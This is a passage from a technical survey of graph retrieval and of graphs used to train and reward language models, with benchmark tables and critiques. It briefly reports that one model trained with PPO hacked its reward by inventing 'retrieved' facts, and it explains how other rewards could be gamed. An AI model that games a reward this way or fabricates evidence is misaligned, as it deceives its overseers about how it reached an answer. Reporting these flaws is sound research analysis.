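Graph retrieval uses computing resources mainly to build the graph and to answer each question. GraphRAG-Bench measured both. In the table, the figure for building the graph comes from one novel of about 56,000 tokens. Zeng and colleagues measured the resources used per question separately, on a mixed collection of textbooks.

| System | Tokens to build the graph for one novel | Prompt per question on novels, *When to use Graphs in RAG* | Tokens per question, Zeng and colleagues |
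|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | No graph | 879 | 4,213 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 329,993 | 1,008 | Not tested |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 251,817 | 4,204 | 16,529 |
| LightRAG | 474,172 | 100,832 | 19,650 |
| GraphRAG, local | 654,673 | 38,707 | Not tested |
| GraphRAG, global | 654,673 | 331,375 | 326,200 |

Building a graph took about 4 to 12 tokens for every token of text. The average global search prompt was almost six times as long as the novel, so a model could have read the whole novel using fewer tokens. Global search makes more sense for a collection far too large to read for each question.

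The size of LightRAG's prompts is uncertain. *When to use Graphs in RAG* gives about 10,000 tokens in its text but ten times as many in its table. Zeng and colleagues' measurement is closer to the lower figure. For global search, the text gives up to 40,000 tokens, but Zeng and colleagues' measurement supports the table's higher figure.

HippoRAG 2's final prompt is almost as short as plain retrieval's, but the system also uses tokens for other work, such as filtering triples. Han and colleagues counted the tokens used at every stage on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. HippoRAG 2 used 17.4 million in total, and plain retrieval used 4.9 million. Filtering and other calls during retrieval accounted for 11.3 million of the difference. HippoRAG 2 scored 0.525 overall, compared with 0.511 for plain retrieval.

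On LongBench-v2, which tests reasoning over long documents, HippoRAG 2 used 220.6 million tokens, nearly seven times as many as plain retrieval, mostly to build the graph. It scored higher than plain retrieval on questions that span several documents (40.3 against 35.1) but lower on questions about a single document (33.8 against 37.5).

On MultiHop-RAG, plain retrieval took just over two minutes to prepare the documents, while Microsoft's GraphRAG took about an hour and a half. Once the graph existed, GraphRAG retrieved faster, taking 1,249 seconds for the whole test compared with 1,724 for plain retrieval. A graph is therefore easier to justify for a stable collection that many people will query than for documents that change every day.

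### Results that depend on older models

Most answers in these tests came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The newest answering model, GPT-4.1, was released in April 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them all, so the accuracy figures describe the systems of that period.

The rankings also changed with the model. On GraphRAG-Bench, plain retrieval and the graph-based HippoRAG 2 tied at retrieving simple facts from the novels when the model was GPT-4o-mini. Both scores fell when Qwen2.5 14B replaced it, but HippoRAG 2 then led by eight points, 54.8 to 46.7. On complex medical questions, the same change raised the score of GraphRAG's local search from 47.0, far below plain retrieval, to 61.6, which was above it.

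There is some evidence that stronger models make better use of a graph. In tests of three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the medical guidelines, HippoRAG 2 beat plain retrieval by an average of about one point with the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and almost five with the largest (14 billion). When Han and colleagues built the graph for GraphRAG's local search with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1% with Llama 3.1 70B writing the answers. The change made almost no difference with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

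Stronger models also answer more questions correctly without retrieval. On Zhang and colleagues' Wikidata questions, GPT-4.1 scored 57.0% without a graph, about halfway between GPT-4o's scores without and with one. That advantage would not carry over to a company's private documents, which no public model was trained on.

### Business documents in late 2026

Developers now try to show the value of graph retrieval by testing it on private and specialised documents. *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* (Kore and Krishnan, 2026), a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, bases its evaluation on 10-Q filings, the quarterly financial reports that American companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

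Microsoft added knowledge graphs to its search service, Foundry IQ, in November 2026, as a public preview. In *How knowledge graphs work in Foundry IQ*, Baeke (2026) tried the feature on 246 documents from a fictional consultancy. One of the questions was how many projects an employee named Amira had worked on. Plain retrieval often gets such a count wrong, because the answer is spread over dozens of documents. With a graph, a program can count the "worked on" links at Amira's node.

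However, counting requires very accurate extraction. If the language model missed four of Amira's twelve projects, the program would count eight, and nothing in the result would show the error. A project recorded under two names would make the count too high. In Foundry IQ, a planning model chooses text search, graph search or a combination for each question, much as in Han and colleagues' experiments.

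Microsoft's *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that adding graphs to plain retrieval improved evidence recall by 43% and cut token use by 52%. Microsoft was testing its own product. In most of the measurements above, graph systems used more tokens per question than plain retrieval. A list of triples could produce such a saving, since a triple is much shorter than the passage it came from, but triples alone gave the worst answers in Han and colleagues' tests. Higher evidence recall does not guarantee better answers either, as the original HippoRAG's results on the novels showed.

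## Graphs as a source of questions and feedback (2025)

GraphRAG, HippoRAG and the other retrieval systems need a graph each time they answer a question. In 2025, several research groups instead used graphs offline, for training work that people previously had to do. Some used a graph to score a model's answers, and others used one to write questions with known answers. Most of this work was in medicine, where large curated graphs already exist and doctors' time is expensive.

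### RLKGF: a graph instead of a reward model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a cheaper variant of learning from human preferences in which a strong language model, rather than a person, compares the answers. *RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) computes a score from a medical graph and uses it directly as the reward in proximal policy optimisation, GRPO's predecessor, so it needs neither comparisons nor a trained reward model.

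The task is narrow. A language model reads a patient's symptoms and names one disease from a fixed list. The graph has a single relation, as in (rhinitis, causes, nasal congestion). For each patient, a program finds the nodes for the reported symptoms, adds every disease linked to them, and then adds the other symptoms of those diseases. It gives each disease in this subgraph two scores:

- **Link score:** as in HippoRAG's personalised PageRank, a random walk from a reported symptom keeps returning to its start, here with probability 0.3 at each step. Diseases that the walk visits often score highly.
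- **Similarity score:** a small graph neural network gives every node a vector that includes information from nodes up to two links away. The score depends on the cosine similarity between the disease's vector and those of the reported symptoms.

The program rescales each set of scores so that it adds up to 1, then combines them:

reward = μ × similarity score + (1 − μ) × link score.

A small fixed value of μ worked best, so the link score has more influence.

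Suppose a patient has ear pain and hearing loss. The graph links otitis externa, an inflammation of the ear canal, to both symptoms and to itchy ears. It links rhinitis to ear pain and nasal congestion. If all links count equally, a walk from ear pain spends 21.8% of its time at otitis externa and 19.4% at rhinitis. A walk from hearing loss spends 36.5% of its time at otitis externa and 4.7% at rhinitis. Naming otitis externa therefore earns a higher reward than naming rhinitis.

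A graph recording which diseases cause which symptoms replaces the human judgement. People decide what goes into the graph, but nobody judges the individual answers. The reward depends only on the disease named, not on whether the explanation is sound.

Yan and colleagues used three public sets of Chinese medical dialogues (GMD, DXY and MZ) and built a fourth set, MED-D, from 3,992 hospital records. These records were unpublished, so language models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They trained seven small open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses for one of these models, Qwen2.5 3B, and for the graph without a language model.

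| Method | GMD (12 diseases) | DXY (5) | MZ (4) | MED-D (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.6 | 45.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| No further training, patient's subgraph in the prompt | 70.5 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 46.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on doctors' diagnoses | 75.5 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 48.2 |
| RLAIF, with GPT-4o-mini comparing answers | 67.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.0 |
| RLKGF | 71.1 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 38.0 |
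| Graph scores alone | 79.1 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.5 |

RLKGF beat RLAIF for all seven models on all four datasets. The average gains were 5.7 points on GMD, 10.7 on DXY, 8.4 on MZ and 2.1 on MED-D. (The paper's text gives 1.21 for MED-D, which does not match its table.) Removing either part of the reward lowered average accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.7 points, so the two parts evidently overlap a good deal.

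The least favorable result for the method is in the last row of the table, where picking the disease with the highest graph score beat every trained model. On MED-D, this was right more than twice as often as the model trained with RLKGF. The reward was informative, but training transferred only part of that information to the model. Anyone who only needs to pick a disease from the list would do better to use the graph directly.

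Besides its better scores on the two smallest sets, RLKGF had one advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which was better transfer to a different dataset. After training on GMD, Qwen2.5 3B scored 61.2% on DXY with RLKGF and 36.8% with supervised fine-tuning, compared with 45.3% without either method.

The graph in these experiments was also unusually complete. When Yan and colleagues replaced it with a separately built medical graph that contained 53% of DXY's links between diseases and symptoms, accuracy on DXY was only 52.4%.

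### Questions written from paths

RLKGF still needed patient records to supply the questions. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, generated the questions from a graph as well, using one that combines diseases from UMLS with a database of drugs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose a starting node.** The probability is proportional to 1 / (*f* + 1), where *f* is how often the node has already appeared in the questions. An unused node is therefore five times as likely to be chosen as one that has appeared four times. Without this rule, well-connected nodes would dominate.
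2. **Walk along a path.** At each node, a program picks one of the outgoing links at random, never returning to a node already on the path. Paths have one, two or three hops in equal numbers.
3. **Write the question.** A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, receives the path and writes a patient case with one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. A program discards questions with formatting errors or near-duplicate options.
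4. **Write the reasoning.** A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, works through the question with the path in view. Its reasoning becomes part of the training example.
5. **Check the result.** Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B each judge whether the answer follows from the case and the path, and whether the path supports every claim in the reasoning. An example survives only if both approve it.

One path leads from diabetes to kidney disease, which diabetes makes more likely, and then to anaemia, which kidney disease causes. A question based on this path could describe a patient with diabetes and anaemia and leave the model to infer the kidney disease. Paths longer than three hops were often unusable because they tended to pass through weak or meaningless relations.

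No doctor takes part in any of these steps, and one of the two checking models also wrote the questions. The resulting questions and answers can depart from the graph. For example, one published test question made in the same way starts from a path that ends with nitric oxide as a treatment for pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs). Nitric oxide is not among the options, and the answer marked correct is sildenafil, a drug that strengthens nitric oxide's effect. That answer is medically reasonable, but it came from the language model's knowledge rather than from the path.

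The procedure produced 24,000 examples. Dedhia and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and called the result QwQ-Med-3. They used the same amount of computation to train each of two other models, QwQ-Med-1 on only the 8,000 one-hop questions and QwQ-Med-2 on the 16,000 questions with one or two hops.

### ICD-Bench

To test these models, Dedhia and colleagues built ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 multiple-choice questions. A language model first sorted the graph's nodes into 15 categories from the International Classification of Diseases, such as diseases of the nervous system. The procedure above then produced 245 questions per category, each starting from a node in that category. Of these, 100 have two hops, 100 have three, 30 have four and 15 have five. The benchmark leaves out one-hop questions, which mostly test memory. No training question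 uses exactly the same path as a test question, although the two may share individual triples.

QwQ-Med-3 scored 10 to 20 points higher than the open models in the comparison. It also beat two leading proprietary models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in all 15 categories. This second comparison was uneven because the open models answered by majority vote over up to 16 attempts, and the proprietary models had one each.

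Kansal and Jha later published QwQ-Med-3's scores by difficulty, with 16 votes per question. The scores fall from 96.8% on the easiest of five groups of questions to 49.7% on the hardest. The original QwQ-32B scored close to zero on the hardest group, partly because that group consists of questions it usually got wrong. Dedhia and colleagues had measured difficulty by how often QwQ-32B answered correctly in 16 attempts.

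A more informative experiment varied the training questions. With 8,000 examples each, three-hop questions produced a better model than one-hop questions, and an equal mixture of one-, two- and three-hop questions produced a better one still. Expanding the mixture to 24,000 questions improved the model further, but by less. On the hardest questions, the model trained only on three-hop questions did better than the one trained on the 8,000-question mixture.

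Gains on other medical tests were much smaller. With majority voting for both models, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 71.6% to 73.3% on MedMCQA, from 91.6% to 92.9% on the medical part of MMLU, and from 78.0% to 78.2% on PubMedQA. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.4%. Dedhia and colleagues argue that these tests mainly measure recall, whereas ICD-Bench requires a model to combine facts. Much of the gain on ICD-Bench may also have come from practice with questions that the same programs had written from the same graph.

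They suggested that the triples on a path could also be used to check a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, which Kansal and Jha tried in 2026. *Lung-R1* (2026) likewise draws training questions from a graph of lung diseases and bases half of the reward on whether the reasoning agrees with the graph.

### DeepDive: making questions harder by hiding names

Paths can also supply practice questions for search agents, language models that look for answers on the web over many steps. Questions in older sets such as HotpotQA usually name at least one clear starting point, while those in BrowseComp, a harder test, describe everything vaguely. For example, one BrowseComp question requires identifying a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, received help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes.

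*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) generates questions of this kind from two public collections, KILT and AMiner, which it treats as graphs. A program walks five to nine steps from a starting node. It considers only nodes with four to eight outgoing links, because very popular nodes make the answer easy to guess and poorly connected ones leave few ways to continue. At each step, a language model picks the candidate that best fits the path so far.

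The program then adds details to each node, such as dates and places, and picks one detail of the last node as the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the question and obscures the clues, for instance by replacing an exact date with a range.

The Curie example shows why obscuring details makes a question harder. "Marie Curie's husband was born in the capital of which country?" gives the agent a name to look up. An obscured version might ask about "a physicist, born in the middle of the nineteenth century, who married a scientist from another country". Many people fit each clue, so the agent has to collect candidates and test them against the remaining clues. DeepDive thus deliberately omits names, whose absence hinders plain retrieval.

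As a final filter, GPT-4o with basic search tools tries each question four times, and only questions that it always gets wrong remain. This removes easy questions, but it can't remove faulty ones, since a model will also fail if the recorded answer is wrong. Vague clues can also fit several answers, because the graph guarantees only that the recorded answer fits the original path.

The process yielded 3,250 questions. Lu and colleagues used about a third of them for supervised fine-tuning of QwQ-32B and the rest for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The agent received an outcome reward of 1 if its answer was correct and every step had the right format, minus a small penalty for repeating similar searches. It searched the live web and never consulted the graph, so the graph was used offline.

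For comparison, other versions were trained on HotpotQA questions. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, QwQ-32B scored 1.9% before training, 4.9% after supervised fine-tuning on HotpotQA, and 7.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the graph questions. The average number of searches and page visits rose from 1.5 to 20.2 with HotpotQA and 32.7 with the graph questions. Reinforcement learning, starting from the model fine-tuned on graph questions, raised the score to 9.2% with HotpotQA questions and 12.0% with graph questions. Training on graph questions also led to higher scores on three other search tests.

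The final model scored 15.3% on the full BrowseComp set. Another version, trained on questions that people wrote with help from OpenAI's o3, reached 22.2%, but those questions cost more to produce than the ones from the graph. Later agents have scored far higher. The Chinese company Z.AI used both sets of questions in training its GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 models.

### Training a model to judge paths

In the projects above, a program used the graph to score answers or produce questions. Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, instead trained language models to judge paths in the graph. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A model might learn to recognise which path connects a patient's symptoms to the right diagnosis, and this might improve its own diagnoses.

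They took 326 notes on intensive-care patients whose diagnoses doctors had recorded. A program found the medical terms in each note and followed every path of up to two hops from them through a UMLS-based graph. It labelled paths valid if they ended at one of the patient's diagnoses and invalid otherwise. This produced 27,535 training examples, which they presented in five formats.

The table shows how supervised fine-tuning on each format changed Qwen2.5 7B's score on that format. The scores are ROUGE-L values from 0 to 100, which measure how closely the wording matches the reference answer, not the percentage of answers that are correct.

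| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one valid path from ten | 18.8 | 52.6 |
| Choose the valid path from two | 78.5 | 74.6 |
| Choose all valid paths from ten | 27.5 | 17.9 |
| Predict the next hop | 1.2 | 16.1 |
| Complete the rest of the path | 3.9 | 18.4 |

Khatwani and colleagues compared eight ways of training a model to choose one path from ten. Four were supervised fine-tuning, averaging the parameters of two fine-tuned models, direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers), and GRPO with a reward of 1 for choosing the valid path. The other four used explanations, written by OpenAI's o3-mini, of why the valid path fitted the patient. The best of these four trained the model both to write the explanation and to choose the path, and then applied GRPO.

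They then gave the trained models new patient notes, with no paths to judge, and asked for diagnoses. The table again gives ROUGE-L scores.

| Model | Choosing a path, before | Choosing a path, best method | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, same path-trained model | Diagnosis, trained on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8 | 85.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7 | 76.9 | 5.7 | 15.9 | 22.2 |
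| Gemma 7B | 26.1 | 84.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 20.7 |

The best path judge based on Qwen2.5 was worse at diagnosis than the same model before training. Gemma hardly changed, and Qwen3 improved from a very low starting point but still did worse than the version trained directly on diagnosis.

Results were better on 251 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from MedQA. The path-trained versions that had done best on the patient notes raised accuracy from 63.7% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 57.0% for Qwen3, and from 31.1% to 43.4% for Gemma. The two Qwen models also scored higher than versions trained on MedQA questions. Transfer was therefore weak mainly when the model had to produce the diagnoses itself.

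### Why better judging did not improve diagnosis

Khatwani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly taught the models a task format rather than a way of reasoning. Poor transfer between the path tasks supports this view. After learning to predict the next hop, Qwen2.5 scored 7.9 at choosing one path from ten, less than half its score before training.

The scoring may be part of the problem, since ROUGE-L penalises synonyms. In one path task, the model wrote "hyperkalemia", the medical term for high potassium, but the reference answer was "K excess". However, when a language model rated the diagnoses against a clinical rubric, the ratings did not show a general improvement either. The average rose from 2.68 to 2.79 for Qwen2.5 but fell for the other two models. The paper attributes the gain to GRPO, although the Qwen2.5 model in that test was made by averaging the parameters of two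 fine-tuned models. The version trained with GRPO had the lowest diagnosis score of the Qwen2.5 models tested.

Kansal and Jha attribute the weak transfer to the lack of a graded curriculum that teaches a model to combine simple facts into longer chains. The ICD-Bench experiments give this some support, because a mixture of path lengths worked better than one-hop questions alone. Khatwani and colleagues used paths of at most two hops and did not build up from short paths to long ones.

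But Kansal and Jha's training differed in many other ways. They used larger models, multiple-choice questions, worked reasoning for every supervised example, and a test made from the same graph as the training data. Nobody has repeated the Khatwani experiment with only the curriculum changed. QwQ-Med-3 was trained with a graded curriculum and also lost accuracy on MedQA, so a curriculum does not ensure transfer to questions from outside the graph.

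The labels are another possible cause, because a path counted as valid whenever it ended at the right diagnosis. This is the lucky-path problem that Lin and colleagues found in 2018. In a published example, the path runs from "Elevated k" through a group of terms labelled "Chronic kidney disease (smq)" to "K excess". The first and last terms both mean high potassium, and the path connects them only because they belong to the same group. A model that learns to recognise such paths learns how the graph organises its terms, which helps little in diagnosing a patient.

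The two tasks also differ in that a judge choosing from ten paths already has the right diagnosis in front of it, whereas a model reading a patient's notes has to think of the diagnosis first. If checking is easier than solving, a good judge need not be good at solving. The RLKGF results are consistent with this, since the graph scored diseases well but the models trained on its scores remained much weaker. Khatwani and colleagues did not use the trained judge to rank another model's proposed diagnoses or to reward that model during training, either of which would have tested the original idea more directly.

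## Training models to search a graph they keep using (2025–2026)

The 2025 projects that drew training questions or scores from a graph did not give the model access to the graph after training. Other groups train models to search a graph, reward them for the results, and have them continue searching a graph after training ends. MINERVA, a path-finding agent from 2017, also searched a graph both during and after training. A language model doing this job can phrase its own searches, read the results and decide when it has read enough.

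### One Graph-R1 episode

*Graph-R1* (Luo, E and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to search an extracted graph over several turns. GPT-4o-mini builds the graph from chunks of 1,200 tokens. It is a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of entities and carries a piece of text. A single link can therefore hold the whole fact "Marie Skłodowska married Pierre Curie in 1895", whereas a triple would drop the date.

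An episode is one attempt at a question, from the first thought to the reward. For "Marie Curie's husband was born in the capital of which country?", an episode could run like this:

1. The model thinks. Between two fixed markers, it writes what it has to find out, here who the husband was and where he was born.
2. It writes a query in ordinary words, such as "Marie Curie's husband".
3. A search program returns the five best-matching facts, and the model reads them. One of them names Pierre Curie.
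4. The model thinks again and chooses between another query and an answer. It might ask for Pierre Curie's birthplace, and then for the country whose capital is Paris.
5. It writes "France" between the markers for an answer, which ends the search.
6. A program scores the whole episode.

The search program combines two rankings. For one, it finds entities similar to those in the query and collects the facts attached to them. For the other, it compares the query directly with the text of each fact. A fact's score is

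1 / (rank in the first list) + 1 / (rank in the second list),

and a list that does not contain the fact adds nothing. A fact that comes second in one list and first in the other scores 1.5, which beats a fact that tops only one list. The program never walks along a path. Each hop happens when the model reads a name in one result and uses it in the next query, which a model could also do with ordinary text.

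The reward has three parts:

reward = −1 + format score + answer score.

The format score is 0.5 for each well-formed step, up to 1. A step is well formed if it contains reasoning followed by a query or an answer, each enclosed in its markers. The answer score is the word overlap (F1) between the answer and the answer key, and it counts only when the format score is 1.

Suppose the model attempts the Curie question four times. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average of 0.29:

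| Episode | Format score | Answer score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three queries, then "France" | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.22 |
| Two queries, then "Paris, France" | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +0.64 |
| One query, then "Poland" | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| "France" straight away | 0.5 | No credit | −0.5 | −1.36 |

A correct answer from memory scores worst, because a model that answers in a single step gets only half of the format score and no credit for the answer. This encourages the model to search the graph at least once, even when it could answer correctly from memory. However, the program does not check the content of the queries or the results. A model can therefore get the full reward by making a pointless query and then answering from memory, or by reaching the right answer by luck along a path in the graph.

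### What training changed

Luo and colleagues used six sets of questions, taking 5,120 from each for training and 128 for testing. Their closest competitor, Search-R1, learns to search ordinary passages by the same kind of reinforcement learning. These are the F1 scores with Qwen2.5 7B:

| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
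| Search-R1 (text) | 41.3 | 50.9 | 22.4 | 45.9 | 50.8 | 66.0 |
| Graph-R1 (graph) | 65.0 | 62.7 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 71.9 |

Each score is based on 128 test questions, so its margin of error is up to about nine points. Chance could explain the differences in the last three columns, but not the leads of about 24 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts.

The ablations show more about where the gains come from. The table averages results on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, again with the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini rated quality on seven criteria, such as correctness and coherence.

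| Version | F1 | Exact match | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| No graph construction | 53.9 | 46.7 | 76.3 |
| No repeated searching | 45.9 | 39.1 | 69.8 |
| No reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 1.6 | 77.4 |

Searching repeatedly added 18 points of F1, and the graph added 10. Reinforcement learning seems to have added far more, at 46 points, but removing it barely changed the quality rating. Long answers get low F1 scores even when they are correct. For example, a 40-word reply that contains "France" scores only 0.05 against a one-word key. Much of what this model learned was probably to keep its answers as short as the key.

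The 3-billion-parameter model also learned to retrieve more relevant evidence. With training, the similarity between what it retrieved and the evidence it needed rose from 12 to 55 out of 100, and its quality rating rose from 52.9 to 77.0.

Starting from a model that reasoned better did not help. When Luo and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, it started higher but relied too much on its own reasoning and finished slightly lower.

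The search skill carried over to new material. A 3-billion-parameter version, trained on a mixture of the six sets, answered questions about medicine, agriculture, computer science and law, as well as questions from a mixed collection, without further training. Its average F1 was 39.3, compared with 24.3 for Search-R1. GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable model, scored 38.6 with a single search of the same kind of graph.

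### KG-R1: a reward for every turn

Graph-R1 gives every turn in an episode the same credit. If the model sends one useless query and two useful ones before it answers correctly, training reinforces all three. KG-R1, the system in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scores each turn separately.

It searches a curated graph with four commands. Two list the relations that leave or enter an entity, and two list the entities at the other end of a given relation. From Marie Curie, the model could list the relations, then follow "married to" to Pierre Curie. Looking up the relations before each of the three hops would take six commands, but the limit is five, so the model would have to guess at least one relation's name.

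Each turn *t* earns

return of turn *t* = turn reward + λ × episode reward.

The turn reward depends on whether the output has the right format and whether the command returned something valid from the graph. The episode reward has one part for a correct final answer and another for retrieving a correct answer at any point, even if the model doesn't then use it. The constant λ sets the balance between the two rewards. Training compares each turn with the average over all turns in 16 attempts at the same question, so a failed command can rank below the other turns of the same successful episode.

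The table shows hit rates for Qwen2.5 3B on the two Freebase test sets, WebQSP and CWQ:

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| Without turn rewards | 69.3% | 52.0% |
| Without the reward for retrieving an answer | 78.7% | 62.6% |
| Without separate credit for each turn | 79.4% | 64.1% |
| PPO in place of GRPO | 59.6% | 35.7% |

The checks on each turn mattered most, although they test only whether a command works, not whether it brings the model closer to an answer. When trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model hacked the reward by writing invented "retrieved" facts into its own output in the format that the checks required.

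The fully trained system did not always depend on the graph either. On CWQ, the retrieved entities included a correct answer for only 52.1% of questions, but the model answered 65.3% correctly, so it got at least 13% of the questions right without having retrieved the answer.

### KG-R1 on graphs it had not seen

The four commands work on any graph with named links, so KG-R1 can move to another graph without retraining. It was trained on WebQSP, which uses Freebase, and tested on four other datasets. SimpleQA and GrailQA also use Freebase, so only T-REx and QALD-10en, which use Wikidata, test it on a new graph. The comparison systems, Think-on-Graph and the related, later Plan-on-Graph, guide the search with prompts and need no training.

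| Test set | Graph | KG-R1 (3B) | Think-on-Graph (7B) | Plan-on-Graph (7B) | Plan-on-Graph (235B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Freebase | 69.2% | 52.4% | 66.4% | 67.9% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 68.6% | 54.7% | 69.9% | 77.9% |
| T-REx | Wikidata | 83.4% | 58.6% | 75.7% | 78.8% |
| QALD-10en | Wikidata | 42.0% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 52.6% |

The small trained model beat all its competitors on T-REx, which comes from matching sentences with Wikidata triples, but lost to every other system in the table on QALD-10en, whose questions experts wrote to be difficult. The paper nevertheless claims that the gains are especially pronounced on both Wikidata datasets.

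The paper also reports that KG-R1 has the highest average, 77.5%, but this average counts every question equally, and T-REx has by far the most questions. If each test set counts equally, KG-R1 averages 65.8%, slightly above Plan-on-Graph with a 7-billion-parameter model (64.5%) and below Plan-on-Graph with a 235-billion-parameter model (69.3%). That is still good for a 3-billion-parameter model. The results suggest that the ability to look up a fact transfers to a new graph more easily than the ability to work through a complicated question.

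### Explore-on-Graph: credit for the path

KG-R1's turn rewards score "married to" and "born in" equally as a first move, because both commands work. *Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a path reward that distinguishes them. A program puts the part of the graph around the question's entities into the prompt, and the model looks for the answer there by reasoning in writing, without sending queries.

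The path reward requires a correct path for each training question, but most test sets list only answers. So a program collects all paths, up to a set length, from the question's entities to the known answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then discards those that do not fit the question's meaning. This step is meant to remove paths that reach the right answer by coincidence, such as one that reaches France through Marie Curie's own citizenship.

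Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that Gemini wrote. It continues with GRPO, first with an outcome reward alone and then with the path reward added:

- The outcome reward is the F1 score of the listed answers.
- The path reward is the number of matched triples divided by the number of triples in the correct path.
- The total is the outcome reward + α × the path reward, where α is a constant.

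A triple counts as matched if its head, relation and tail all appear somewhere in the reasoning. If the model traces the Curie question as far as Paris, never mentions France and answers "Poland", it gets 0 for the answer and 2/3 for the path. The path score does not depend on a correct answer, so the model can learn from partial success.

Matching words is a crude test, since it would count "Marie Curie was never married to Pierre Curie" as a match. A model could also earn the full path reward by copying the graph from its prompt, though there is no sign that it learned to do so. Yan and colleagues penalised responses longer than 3,000 tokens during training, and on CWQ the model trained with the path reward averaged 1,528 tokens per response, compared with 2,067 for the model trained without it.

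These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | CWQ hit rate | CWQ F1 | WebQSP hit rate | WebQSP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.5% | 62.1 | 86.3% | 74.5 |
| With outcome reward | 81.5% | 70.8 | 90.2% | 77.3 |
| With outcome and path rewards | 82.6% | 73.9 | 92.8% | 81.3 |

The paper's main table gives 86.6% and 77.9 for CWQ, but its other tables, including one that averages three runs, give the lower figures. Most of the improvement on CWQ came from the outcome reward. The path reward added 1.1 points to the hit rate there and 3.1 to F1, so it mainly helped the model find more answers to questions that have several. It also raised the share of correct-path triples the model found from 68.9% to 72.3%.

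The form of the outcome reward mattered more. When Yan and colleagues gave credit for a single correct answer instead of using the F1 score, the hit rate on CWQ fell to 62.7%, lower than before reinforcement learning. A more elaborate path reward, based on how many edits would turn the model's graph into the correct one, did worse than simple matching.

GPT-5 scored 74.1% on CWQ with the same prompts, well below the small trained model. The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained on questions from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues judged only about half of a sample of CWQ's answers to be correct, so the trained model may have partly learned to predict what the answer key contains.

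Yan and colleagues' showcase example also raises a doubt about the model's reasoning. The question asks which country imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736, but the graph in the prompt doesn't include the ISO number. The model writes that the correct answer is Sudan and that it needs a path leading there, then chooses one through an unlabelled node. Gemini was given the answer to each question when it wrote the training examples, so the model may have learned from them to work backwards from an answer. A path reward can't detect this, because the path contains the same triples whether the model finds it before or after the answer.

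### SCPRM: a wrong step that stays wrong

Explore-on-Graph counts matched triples and ignores the wrong steps between them. Process rewards that average step scores have a related fault, because good steps can make up for a bad one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCPRM* that this is unacceptable in medicine and law, and they multiply the scores instead.

Their model reads the question and the path so far, and estimates the probability *p* that the newest step is wrong. The score of a path with *k* steps is

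(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ) × *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ, explained below, is also between 0 and 1. (In practice they add logarithms, which gives the same ranking.) Leaving *w* aside, compare a path of three fairly good steps with one in which two excellent steps surround a bad one:

| Probability that each step is right | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| 0.98, 0.20, 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

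The path with the bad step has the higher average but the lower product. Since no probability exceeds 1, a step with a probability of 0.2 keeps the product at or below 0.2, however probable the other steps are.

A drawback of multiplication is that every extra hop lowers the score. If each step in the Curie graph has a probability of 0.9, the single hop from Marie Curie to Warsaw scores 0.9, while the correct three-hop path to France scores 0.73. The factor *w* corrects for this by estimating how closely the path so far matches the kinds of entity the question requires, here a person, another person, a city and a country. If *w* were 0.3 for the short path and 0.9 for the complete one, their scores would become 0.27 and 0.66.

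To train *w*, a language model writes the expected sequence for each question, and people review it. A fixed program turns this sequence and the path's own sequence into vectors. The target for *w* is e^(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the two vectors.

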